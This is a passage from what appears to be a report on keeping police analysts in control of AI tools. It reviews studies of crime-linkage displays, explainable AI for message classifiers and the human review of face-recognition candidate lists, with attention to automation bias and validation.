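| 1 | 10 (6 min) | 24 (17 min) | 29 (21 min) |
| 2 | 19 (8 min) | 22 (7 min) | 20 (4 min) |
| 3 | 29 (78 min) | 22 (60 min) | 22 (89 min) |
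| 4 | 4 (47 min) | 1 (19 sec) | 1 (11 sec) |
| 5 | 9 (7 min) | 11 (8 min) | Did not take part |
| 6 | 38 (129 min) | 18 (72 min) | Did not take part |

Woodhams and colleagues see this as evidence that analysts frequently checked the tool's suggestions against their traditional method. That seems right for most of the group, but the individual figures vary too much for an average to be much use. In the third series, Analyst 2 opened the matrix 20 times for about 11 seconds each, long enough to look for one or two important behaviours but not to read dozens of columns. Analyst 6 had it open for 129 minutes during the first series, longer than most whole sessions, and probably left it on the screen while working on something else.

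Analyst 4 almost stopped using the matrix after the first series. The analyst may have relied too much on the ranking, or may have preferred to read the full records in another database. A supervisor could not tell which from the log alone. A count of how often someone opened the matrix can help a supervisor decide whom to talk to, but it is poor evidence of whether that person checked the ranking.

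The average time per opening fell from 2.5 minutes in the first series to 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues suggest that the analysts needed less time as they got used to the tool. But the second drop is due to who took part. Among the four analysts who completed all three series, the average rose from 1.2 minutes in the second to 1.6 in the third. A steady decline could also mean that people check less as they grow comfortable with a tool. With so few analysts, the figures don't support either explanation beyond the first series.

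In 260 of the 279 openings, the analyst compared the index offence with only one other crime, although the designers had allowed for several at once. The designers could therefore simplify the screen, for instance by showing the main shared behaviours of one pair beside the ranked list and keeping the full matrix for a closer look.

### The chart that was wrong

During the study, participants pointed out that the radar plot showed incorrect data. The algorithm that calculated the plot's values was faulty, so Woodhams and colleagues discarded all their results about the plot.

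This is the study's most direct evidence that analysts can catch an error, although nobody had planned it as a test. Woodhams and colleagues don't report how many of the six analysts noticed or how long it took them. The error was easier to catch because the chart covered the same five features as the coloured cells and the analysts could look up the underlying records. A wrong value in one place would have conflicted with the correct value elsewhere. If the screen had shown only a single score, the same kind of fault could easily have gone unnoticed.

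The developers had tested the models' predictions extensively before they built the display, but those tests could not reveal errors in the chart. A simple precaution is to enter a few pairs of crimes with known distances, dates and victims' ages, and check that every part of the screen shows the right values. The analysts saw the faulty chart while using LATIS, which may have lowered their opinion of the whole tool.

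### Design choices that keep the analyst in control

The most important choice is to show evidence that doesn't come from the model next to the model's output. This makes checking quick and can overcome disuse. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant for security analysts who investigate attacks on computer networks. Its answers were correct, but the analysts were unwilling to accept them, and one repeated every query by hand. In more than four weeks they used it on only three cases. The developers then added screenshots from the original sources, and the analysts became much more willing to use it. However, people who are willing to use a tool may still not check its output carefully, and a screenshot can reassure people who never read it. Evidence also takes up space, as the size of the LATIS matrix shows.

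When the output is a paragraph instead of a score, the evidence has to be linked to each sentence. Coscia and Endert (2025) built *VisPile*, a prototype for US intelligence analysts in which a language model summarises groups of documents and answers questions about them. They refined it through focus groups held every two weeks. A "Link" button matches each sentence of the model's answer to the most similar sentence in the sources. Six analysts tried the prototype for an hour each on 845 invented news reports about a kidnapping. The model, which is now several generations old, made up the meaning of an acronym, gave inconsistent answers and missed a fact. Three of the analysts used the button to check its output.

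The button's weakness is that a similar sentence is not always a supporting one. For example, "He denied meeting Carter" looks a lot like "He met Carter". The button also can't reveal what the model left out, since a missing fact has no sentence to click on. For that, VisPile has a "Suggest" button that searches the whole collection for more documents related to the answer. One analyst used it to look for a fact that the model had failed to provide, but the analyst already knew the fact was there.

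Analysts also need to keep their place. One LATIS participant wanted to grey out crimes after considering them, because it was easy to get lost in the list when switching between databases. This is easy to build and prevents duplicated work, but a colleague could take a grey row to mean that the analyst ruled the crime out after only glancing at it. Separate labels for "opened", "compared" and "rejected" would make the difference clear. The software should also alert the analyst if someone adds new information to a rejected crime's record.

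Hiding irrelevant material is harder to get right. Three participants wanted to hide columns in the matrix, and one wanted to remove from the ranked list any features that did not matter in a particular case. Hiding columns is a reasonable request when the screen shows a hundred of them. But an analyst who already believes that two crimes are linked may hide the columns in which they differ, so that the rest look like a perfect match. The software could show how many columns are hidden and how many of those contain differences, and record the choice in the audit trail. Removing a feature from the list raises another problem. If the tool only hides the cell, the feature still affects the score unseen. If the tool recalculates the ranking, the analyst can keep removing features until her preferred suspect's crimes rank highest. Recalculation is more transparent, provided that the original ranking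 stays available beside the new one.

Showing uncertainty helps people decide where to spend their time. Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, tested a prototype that flags possible incidents in video from patrol robots. They designed it around the needs of five officers in Virginia, then had nine officers try it on footage of staged incidents. Each alert appears as a card with a still image, a description, a reason and a confidence level of high, medium or low. One detective would check a low-confidence alert carefully but "rely more on the detection" when confidence was high. Confidence levels are meant to be used this way, but this works only if high-confidence alerts are right more often. In this prototype the model generates the confidence levels itself, and Zhou and colleagues justify this by citing other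 research on language models instead of testing it on their footage. A force should run that test before its officers check high-confidence alerts less carefully.

Finally, people should be able to reject an output as easily as they accept it. This was essential for the video prototype because more than half of its alerts were false. The developers had chosen to accept more false alarms so that the tool would miss fewer incidents, though it still missed about a third. Six of the nine officers said the cards let them dismiss many false alarms at a glance, and all nine felt the tool saved work compared with watching all the footage.

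The officers may not have noticed that they can lose good leads by rejecting alerts quickly. The software chooses the frame with the most distinct objects as the still image, and that frame does not necessarily show the incident. The officers reported that the incidents the software missed were often small, brief, badly lit or at the edge of the picture. An incident of that kind could trigger a correct alert but be invisible in the still, so an officer who judged by the still would wrongly dismiss the alert. Playing a few seconds of video before the "dismiss" button becomes active would reduce this risk, but it would add a few seconds to every false alarm. The delay is worthwhile for serious incidents. For hundreds of minor ones, a supervisor could instead review a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

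## Explaining an output to a user without technical training

An explanation is the information a tool shows with an output to account for it, such as the confidence level beside a video alert. Explanations could help a detective notice when a tool is wrong. Researchers also recommend them as a way to persuade people to accept a tool. *XAI-CF* (2024), a paper on computer forensics, treats trust as one of the most important conditions for accepting AI in that field, and proposes explainable AI (methods that make a model's workings understandable to people) as a way to build it. But more trust is an improvement only if people place it in correct outputs.

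### One message, explained five ways

Suppose a detective in an extortion case uses a program to sort the messages on a suspect's phone into "threat" and "not a threat". The program flags "Bring my charger tonight or you're dead" as a threat, scoring it 0.80, well above the threshold of 0.50. Most people would take the message for a joke between friends. The numbers here are invented, but investigators may meet each kind of explanation described below.

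**Feature contributions.** A feature is anything in the input that the model uses, here a word or phrase. The model starts with a negative number because most messages are harmless, then adds a weight for each feature in the message.

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 |
| "dead" | +2.6 |
| "or you're" | +1.1 |
| "tonight" | +0.3 |
| "charger" | −0.6 |
| Total | +1.4 |

The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, so a total of 1.4 becomes 0.80. The detective can see that the score depends mainly on "dead" and that "charger", the word that shows the message is a joke, has little effect. The coloured cells in LATIS show the same kind of information without the arithmetic.

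In *A User-Centered Explainable AI Visualization Study for Enhancing Decision Making*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, police decision-makers who saw a simple display could name the features behind a risk classification but could not tell which had contributed more. Sorting the features by contribution and showing only the top few would probably help.

**Highlighted words.** The program colours only "or you're dead" in the message. Utrecht University's *Responsible and transparent AI* says researchers who work with the Dutch police call such passages rationales, meaning words or sentences from the input that explain a prediction. A detective can take in a highlight at a glance, but this one shows only words that supported the flag and leaves out "charger", which lowered the score. A second colour for words that lowered the score would fix this.

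The program can explain its output by showing the most similar messages in its training data, such as "Bring the cash tonight or you're dead", which officers had labelled a threat. A detective can see without any statistics that the old message is about money and the new one is about a charger. The program should also show the closest harmless messages, such as "Save me some pizza or you're dead", because almost any message will look threatening if it is compared only with past threats. The comparison may still mislead the detective if an officer labelled the old messages wrongly.

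**What would have changed the result.** If the message ended "or you're cooking", the total would fall to −1.2 and the score to 0.23, so the program would not flag it. Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation. Marcel Robeer, who researched the method for the Dutch police, uses it to look for faults. Utrecht University's *An AI toolkit for uncovering hidden biases in police algorithms* gives the example of a program that flags "I'll DESTROY you!" as a threat. If the program no longer flags the message without the capitals and exclamation mark, something is wrong with the model. Counterfactuals are therefore more useful than a highlight for finding errors, but a message has many possible variations and the program has to select which to show.

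A program might report that it is "80% confident" that a message is a threat. This doesn't explain why it flagged the message, and the figure is accurate only if about 80 of every 100 messages with that score are threats, which depends heavily on the material. Suppose a program catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. In a test where half the messages are threats, about 95% of its flags are right. On a phone with 20 threats among 10,000 messages, it flags 18 threats and 499 harmless messages, so only about 3% of its flags are right. A force should therefore take its confidence figures from tests on phones like the ones it seizes.

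None of these explanations reveals what the sender meant. Robeer writes that explainable AI often shows which correlations exist "but not why they exist". The word "dead" was associated with threats in the training data, but the detective still has to find out whether this message is a threat.

### Faithful or merely plausible

A faithful explanation describes what the model did, while a plausible one sounds right to the person reading it. An investigator looking at the screen can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

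Suppose a larger model flags the charger message because it is short, as nearly all the threats in its training data were. Beside the flag, a language model writes, "The sender demands an item and threatens to kill the recipient." That is a sensible reason for a person to worry about the message, but it played no part in the larger model's calculation. The detective would see a good reason for the flag and have no idea that the message was actually flagged for its length.

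A fairly simple way to test an explanation is to replace the word it gives as the reason and see whether the message's score changes. If that word is "dead" and the score stays at 0.80 after it is replaced, the explanation is probably wrong. Detectives have no time to test every message, so the developers should test several hundred before detectives use the tool and report how often replacing the word changed the score.

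A faithful explanation can look absurd, and it is most valuable when it does, because it can reveal a fault in the program. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, show a heat map for a program that mistook a banana for a handgun. The map colours the parts of the picture that influenced the result, which gives developers a place to start looking for the cause. They also describe how a program could learn to recognise deepfakes by image size and format because the fakes in its training data differed from the real pictures in these ways. An explanation adjusted to sound reasonable would hide this sort of fault. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, a dissertation, uses a better method, applying faithful explanations during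 training so that the model itself learns to work in a way that people find plausible.

### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

The program with the table of word weights is an interpretable model, meaning a person can follow its calculation. The table is a faithful explanation of the output because the program uses those weights to calculate it. Large neural networks have too many internal values for a person to follow, so developers use a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards.

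Zocholl and colleagues describe two main ways to explain a model's output. Some methods repeatedly change parts of the input and record how the output changes. They work on any model but need a lot of computing. Others trace the output back through the model's internal values. These need little computing but require access to those values, which a police force that rents a commercial tool may not have.

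These methods often disagree. Zocholl and colleagues applied four of them to the same model and picture and got four clearly different heat maps. They see no theoretical solution in sight, and report that practitioners either use several methods together or choose one for its mathematical properties or from personal preference. This should worry buyers, because a vendor can choose the most reassuring map for its brochure. An odd-looking map is also hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the model or in the method that produced the map.

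Interpretable models are easier to explain, but they can be less accurate. Given the message "My phone is dead", the word-weight program adds 2.6 to −2.0 and converts the sum to a score of 0.65, so it flags a flat battery as a threat. A larger model that considers context would probably avoid this. According to Zocholl and colleagues, simple models can match complex ones on easier tasks but can't perform some harder ones at all. A force should compare both kinds on its own material. If the simple model is nearly as accurate, it is the better choice, because anyone can see why it goes wrong. If it misses many more threats, being easy to explain doesn't make up for that.

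### Whether explanations raise trust

A Dutch experiment tested this on police officers, using escape-route predictions like those mentioned earlier. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, sent an online survey to about 400 officers with street experience. The survey had three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing), and 124 officers completed at least one, giving 294 responses. In each scenario, the officer chose between two places from which to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

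The researchers randomly varied whether the recommended place matched or went against what officers usually think, and whether it came with a one-sentence reason. Officers interviewed beforehand had said, for example, that cash-machine robbers nearly always escape by fast car along a motorway, so a place near the motorway was the expected choice. In the robbery case, the reason given for the unexpected place was that suspects could then not escape into the neighbouring town.

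Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against officers' judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matching officers' judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment. The difference was 0.38 points and statistically significant after accounting for repeated answers from the same person. The explanations had no significant effect. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias (favouring information that supports what they already think) rather than automation bias. They note that officers can therefore resist faulty advice, but that a fair system may be unable to correct an officer's prejudice.

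The finding about matching advice seems sound, but it is easy to exaggerate. Officers' trust in unexpected advice was still above the midpoint of the scale, so they were cautious about it but did not dismiss it. Neither place was the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether their caution was wise. The evidence on whether they followed the program is even weaker, because an officer who ignores it will still appear to follow it whenever it recommends the place she would have chosen anyway. The researchers had a group that received no AI advice, but left it out because it did not suit their hypotheses. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, though this result only just reached the usual level of significance.

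The lack of a significant effect also does not rule out a sizeable one. The likely range for the effect of explanations runs from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.40, which would be as large as the effect of matching advice. The observed gain came entirely from unexpected advice, where an explanation could help most, although this pattern could easily be chance. The explanations gave only bare reasons, with nothing for the officer to check. A count of past robbers who had fled towards the town might have been more persuasive.

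Dutch citizens, however, trusted police recommendations more when they came with an explanation. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to make recommendations to the public. The first of two experiments, with 717 people, compared explanations of the procedure, explanations of the reasons, and both together. All three raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added specific instructions for getting the outcome the person wanted. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues conclude that explanations in any form strengthen trust.

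The two results are compatible. An officer can weigh the system's advice against years of professional judgment, which a citizen who deals with the police once does not have. The citizen experiments were also larger, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. If so, this is good for public service but bad for oversight, because people will also trust a system more when the reason it gives is poor.

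### Whether explanations improve decisions

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, measured decisions as well as trust. (The title comes from a participant's comment.) Participants chose which of several crime hotspots the police should patrol. In each of eight rounds, they read notes like those in an officer's diary, made a choice, saw a simulated AI system's choice and then made a final decision. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one in text, graphics or both. The explanations combined several of the kinds described above, including the percentage contributed by each factor, a similar past case and a confidence score.

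Twelve retired Dutch officers took part, because serving officers were reluctant to participate. Those who saw explanations with both text and graphics reported more trust than the others (an average of 61 versus 41, on a scale from −100 to 100), but their decisions were no better. Among 180 members of the public, explanations affected neither trust nor the quality of decisions, although people found the graphics useful. Twelve of them said they simply accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

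The officers' trust rose without an improvement in their performance, as critics of explanations fear. But with 12 officers in four groups, the higher trust figure comes from about three people. The design also gave explanations little chance to help. The researchers decided in advance which hotspot was correct, and the AI was right in four of the eight rounds. Its accuracy was the same whether or not they had classed it as trustworthy, so a participant who judged its trustworthiness perfectly would have learned nothing about when to follow it. The study shows that trust can rise without better decisions, but it is weak evidence that explanations can't improve them. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend judging such tools by the quality of people's decisions instead of by their trust, which is good advice even if one discounts their results.

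### What professionals want, say and do

In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) studied Dutch police employees who use a text classifier. The employees cared a great deal about whether explanations were usable and useful, and less about whether they were interpretable. According to Nowack and colleagues, these employees had a positive attitude to AI, so some of them may have felt little need to question the tool. Their preference is still reasonable, because a detective with thousands of messages wants to know which to open and what to check in them, and she can't learn that from the size of each weight.

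However, explanations that users like can still mislead them. Zocholl and colleagues cite the same research for cases where people without a prior opinion misread an explanation and made a decision that contradicted both it and the model's output. The recommended remedies are plain language, few words, a single number, and testing whether users interpret the result correctly. For the charger message, the screen might read: "Flagged mainly because of 'or you're dead'. On phones like this one, about 3 in every 100 flags are real threats."

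Professionals' stated trust in a tool is a poor guide to how they will use it. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 Americans in late 2022, of whom about 29% had worked in law enforcement and most of the rest in legal jobs. In one experiment, participants estimated how likely defendants were to commit another felony. They could then revise their estimates after seeing advice that supposedly came from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey. The advice was the same whatever its source. Most people stayed closer to their own estimate than to the advice, but they gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but then changed their predictions to match the algorithm's completely, while another called algorithms good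 but ignored the advice.

In a second experiment, participants said whether they would approve a search warrant in a robbery case. The identification came from an anonymous informant, an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots, or a facial recognition program, and the source was always "75%" sure. Support for the warrant was almost the same for the eyewitness and the program, and about five points higher than for the informant. Some participants who worried about racial bias in the technology still said they would probably issue the warrant. The scenario favored the program by making it "75%" sure, because a real face search returns only a similarity score. In sentencing, participants gave an algorithm about as much weight as they gave a judge but less than they gave a probation officer or a prosecutor, so their reliance varied with the task.

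Kennedy and colleagues did not test explanations, but their results matter here because a vendor can easily report that officers "trust the tool more" after seeing its explanations. That could be true even if the officers use the tool exactly as they did before, or have started to accept its mistakes.

### Explanation or validation

Zocholl and colleagues consider explanation methods the most promising way to help people understand AI, once staff have had proper training. They accept that no known method is guaranteed to reflect fully how a model works, and that a convincing explanation can itself cause automation bias. But they argue that doing without these methods is riskier than developing them further.

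*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), a book chapter that draws on research at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, describes explanation as one of several factors that influence whether a person relies on AI appropriately. Its effect depends on the person, the task and the organisation. Ideally, an explanation gives an officer grounds to follow the advice, reject it or cross-check it. The option to cross-check is useful because a screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons forces the officer to decide even when it would be more sensible to check something else first.

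Others would validate the tool first, measuring how often it is right before trying to explain its outputs. Robeer's work leans this way. Police data scientists use his software, Explabox, to test whether a model behaves fairly and reliably. The argument for validation is strong because a test on 1,000 messages with known answers gives an error rate, which no explanation of a single message can provide. Accuracy also reduces the need for explanations, as Zocholl and colleagues themselves point out.

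But validation can miss faults as well. If file format separates deepfakes from real pictures in both the training and test sets, a program that relies on it will score highly, and a faithful explanation may expose the fault. An error rate is also an average, so the detective can't use it to determine whether the charger message is one of the errors. Validation is the right basis for deciding whether to use a tool at all, and explanations are useful for finding faults during testing and for directing an investigator to the evidence she should check. A force that can do only one should choose validation, because explaining a tool's outputs faithfully is of little use if they are usually wrong.

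### What to show to whom

People need explanations most when a tool wrongly picks someone out. Zocholl and colleagues give the example of a system that spots wanted people in public. An innocent person whom police stop has good reason to ask why, while a fugitive already knows. If the system misses the fugitive, nobody asks for an explanation. Investigators also get no explanation for what a program misses, because explanations appear only beside the messages it flags.

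The law covers some of these needs. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act calls for people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system to be given "clear and meaningful explanations" of the decision's main elements. For the wider public, UNICRI's *AI4Citizens Transparency in Action Recommendations* (2026), guidance from a United Nations crime and justice institute, defines transparency as being open about which AI systems police use or plan to use, for what purposes and with which processes. It advises police forces to talk realistically about mistakes and to specify what they can't share and why.

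The following is a reasonable division. It leaves out jurors, whose explanations also have to satisfy the rules of evidence.

| Person | What to show | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The main reason for the output, the source material around it and one tested error rate | Long lists of percentages |
| Supervisor | The investigator's own judgment, the tool's output and what she has checked | A persuasive explanation without the evidence |
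| Data scientist or tester | Contributions across many cases, counterfactual tests and the results of several explanation methods | Relying on one heat map |
| Person affected, and their lawyer | The main reasons for the decision, the tool's part in it and how to challenge it | A general description of the software |
| Public | Which tools police use, for what, how well they work and what has gone wrong | Success stories alone |

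Openness can sometimes do harm. For example, publishing the list of words that trigger a threat detector would help offenders avoid them. A police force can publish the detector's purpose and error rates without the list, but a person facing a serious decision has a much stronger claim to the details than a curious member of the public.

### Telling better decisions from greater confidence

To find out whether an explanation helps, a police force needs cases with known answers, including some that the tool gets wrong. Officers first judge each case without the tool. They then see the tool's output, and half of the officers, chosen at random, also see an explanation. All of them then decide again.

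Overall accuracy is not enough to interpret the results. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose separately measuring how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right resist wrong advice. In an experiment with 200 participants, they showed that explanations influence reliance measured this way.

Suppose each group of officers initially disagrees with the tool on 60 messages. The tool is right about 40 of them and wrong about 20.

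| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Resisted wrong advice | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 35 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The officers with explanations had mostly become more willing to agree with the tool. They made three more correct decisions, which a vendor would no doubt report as an improvement, but the number of the tool's errors that they accepted rose from five to 12. When a tool's output could lead to an arrest, those extra errors outweigh the three extra correct decisions. An explanation that helped officers tell good advice from bad would improve either of the first two rows without worsening the other.

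Two additions would make the test more informative. Some officers could see an empty explanation of the same length, such as "The program flagged this message because it resembles patterns in its data." If that raises their confidence as much as the real explanation does, the real one's content isn't the cause. The testers could also ask officers to predict which other messages the program will flag. An officer who understands why the word-weight program flagged the charger message should expect it to flag "My phone is dead" too.

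## Reviewing the candidates a face or fingerprint search returns

The reviewer of a face search has only the probe image, a set of custody photographs and perhaps a score beside each one, and must decide by eye whether any of the photographs shows the person in the probe. People are much worse at this with strangers than with friends, but most assume they can do it because they recognise their friends even in bad photographs. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, put the usual error rate at 10–30% when people compare just two pictures. A candidate list is harder because the software has selected every face on it for its likeness to the probe.

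### Choosing the picture and running the search

An investigator often picks the probe image from several seconds of footage. A good probe image shows a single face, in focus, evenly lit and turned towards the camera. British inspectors found in 2026 that police were submitting blurred photographs and frames with several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the program that searches Britain's national police database, mentions cases where a small face in the background caused a false match.

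The search also depends on the quality of the stored photographs. Scotland's biometrics commissioner found that a "sizeable proportion" of the custody images taken there between 2019 and 2024 were too poor for face searching (Jacques, 2025, *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected*). If the robber's photograph is one of these, the list may contain only other people, and nothing on the screen will show this.

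A detective who already has a suspect can bias the search at this point. Given ten usable frames, she may pick the one in which the robber looks most like the suspect. She may also crop or brighten the picture and search again until a convincing face turns up, and each new search can return different lookalikes. The remedy is to choose the frame for its quality, before anyone has suggested a name, and to log every search, including those that found nobody.

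### Setting the threshold and the length of the list

The National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and hid their pictures among about 180,000 police images. It then ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, which is close to perfect. But without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a full list of strangers. The laboratory therefore measured both kinds of search at five thresholds:

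| Threshold | Person not in the database: search returned a stranger | Person in the database: search found them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches and half the people it is looking for are in the database. At 0.70 it finds 499 of them, but 163 of the other 500 searches return at least one stranger. At 0.85 it finds 487, and only one of the other 500 searches does. Losing 12 identifications to avoid 162 misleading lists seems worthwhile. Going up to 0.90 loses about 27 more identifications to avoid the last misleading list, which is much harder to justify.

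A force can't simply copy these figures. The test pictures were mostly sharp, and a true match scores lower when the probe is a blurred still from a shop camera, so a high threshold rules out more true matches in practice than in the tests. The National Physical Laboratory says thresholds are not comparable between programs, so 0.80 may be strict in one product and lax in another. The best way to choose a threshold is to test several on the force's own solved cases.

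List length involves a similar choice. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces, but its pictures were sharp, and the right face was in the first two places in every search except one, in which the program could not process the face. With a poor probe image, the right face may be much further down. But long lists tire people and give them more wrong faces to choose from, and *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites research in which long lists reduced accuracy. A short list is the sensible default, with a longer one for serious cases where somebody has time to examine it properly.

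The laboratory's 180,000 police images came from about 116,000 people, because some had been in custody more than once. A man with three custody photographs can take three places on the candidate list, and a reviewer may misread this as the program finding him three times. The software should group each person's photographs together.

### Comparing the candidates

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how accurately people review the candidates a face search returns. The researchers built lists of eight faces from real Australian passport photographs, using an earlier version of the program that the National Physical Laboratory tested. Half the lists included one older photograph of the person in the probe, and the other half contained only strangers. In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each without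 a time limit. The students judged 45% of the adult lists and 39% of the child lists correctly.

The second experiment gave three groups 180 lists each, with 18 seconds per list:

| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

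The passport staff averaged eight years in the job but did no better than the untrained group. Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50% without finding anybody. The specialists did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, although they missed the right face about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for police work, because a wrong pick puts a stranger under suspicion.

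### What scores, order and biographies do to a reviewer

These errors occurred although nothing on the screen could have biased anyone. A police reviewer may also know who the candidates are and what the detective thinks of them. Such information should not affect the comparison, but it can influence even trained people, an effect called contextual bias. In an early experiment by Dror and Charlton (2006), fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after being told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

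The order of a list can have a similar effect. Dror and colleagues (2012) ran real fingerprint searches, shuffled the results and gave them to examiners as if the computer had ranked them. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. This is good evidence of automation bias in experts because the order was random.

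Stewart and Kukucka tested the same idea on faces, with 149 American adults recruited online. In each of two tasks, every participant compared a surveillance picture from a real case with three similar-looking people, none of whom was the perpetrator. In one task the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other they had short biographies: one had committed similar crimes, one was in prison when this crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and biographies at random.

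| Information beside the face | Average likeness rating (1–7) | Share of wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People rated a face as more like the perpetrator when it had a higher score, but they weren't more likely to pick it. A criminal record had a weaker effect on these ratings, but the man who had one received half of all the wrong picks in his task.

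The experiment is too limited to show that scores are harmless and biographies are not. The faces were all white in the score task and all Black in the biography task, and most participants were white, so the second task may have been harder for them. The first candidate always had the score of 98, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a high score from that of coming first. The participants were also not very attentive, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when the researchers tested their memory of the candidates.

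That inattention may explain why 22 people picked the man who was in prison at the time of the crime. His imprisonment should not affect the reviewer's judgment of how alike two faces look, but it matters a great deal to the investigation. Someone therefore has to check it, preferably after the reviewer has recorded that judgment.

Telling reviewers to ignore a machine's answer does not stop it from influencing their decisions. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed 30 students 210 pairs of faces, each with an on-screen label of "same", "different" or "unresolved". The students were told that some labels were wrong and to ignore all of them. When two pictures showed the same person, the students were right 81% of the time with a correct label and 72% with a wrong one. For pictures of different people, the figures were 69% and 61%.

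### Recording the conclusion

The reviewer's options should include "possible match", "no match found" and "picture too poor to compare". Without the last option, she has to guess when a face is blurred. "No match found" means only that she did not find the person, who may still be in the database. The record should also contain the whole candidate list and the features that agreed or differed, because someone who sees only the two matched pictures may put too much trust in a possible match picked from 50 similar faces.

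The reviewer's confidence is of little use to anyone reading the record. In the main experiment by Carragher and colleagues, people's confidence in their ability was not significantly related to their accuracy. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found only a weak link between people's estimates of their accuracy and their actual accuracy. A supervisor should therefore ask what the reviewer saw and give little weight to how sure she sounds.

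### People and algorithm together

Experiments with pairs of faces suggest that a reviewer and an algorithm only partly correct each other's mistakes. Carragher and colleagues asked 160 Americans to judge 40 pairs alone and another 40 with the verdict of a simulated system in view. They told participants, correctly, that the system was right 95% of the time. Participants scored 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system's help, but would have scored about 95% by always agreeing with it. Five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock had the same outcome. People overturned correct verdicts and also accepted wrong ones, so disuse and over-reliance occurred in the same task.

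Mueller and colleagues used a real algorithm that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs. They told 110 Londoners that it had scored over 99.9% on similar tests. Its advice improved the participants' accuracy, but none of them got every pair right.

These results may justify removing the reviewer from checks of a passport against its owner. Database searches still need a reviewer, though reviewers are less reliable than official descriptions of "human review" imply. When the person isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, so if the top candidate automatically became the suspect, police would investigate a stranger. A very high threshold would prevent most of these errors, but it would also lose many true matches from poor pictures.

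### How far the experiments apply to police

The passport results are probably the closest to police practice, because they involve real candidate lists and people who check them for a living. The time limit doesn't explain the poor scores, since the students who had no limit did no better. But the two photographs of each adult were almost ten years apart on average, which made the task harder than searching for someone police photographed last year. Police probes, however, are usually worse than passport photographs, which makes police searches harder. The error rate in a police unit could therefore be above or below 50%, and a force can find out only by testing its own staff.

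Results from members of the public apply best to investigators with little training, who are common. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report in which only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Stewart and Kukucka also expect stronger bias in real searches, where the lists are longer and the faces more alike. On the other hand, professional examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, although the fingerprint experiments show that this caution does not protect them from bias.

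The studies of paired faces are the least transferable. They help show how people respond to an algorithm's advice, but they can't provide an error rate for a search of millions of photographs.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

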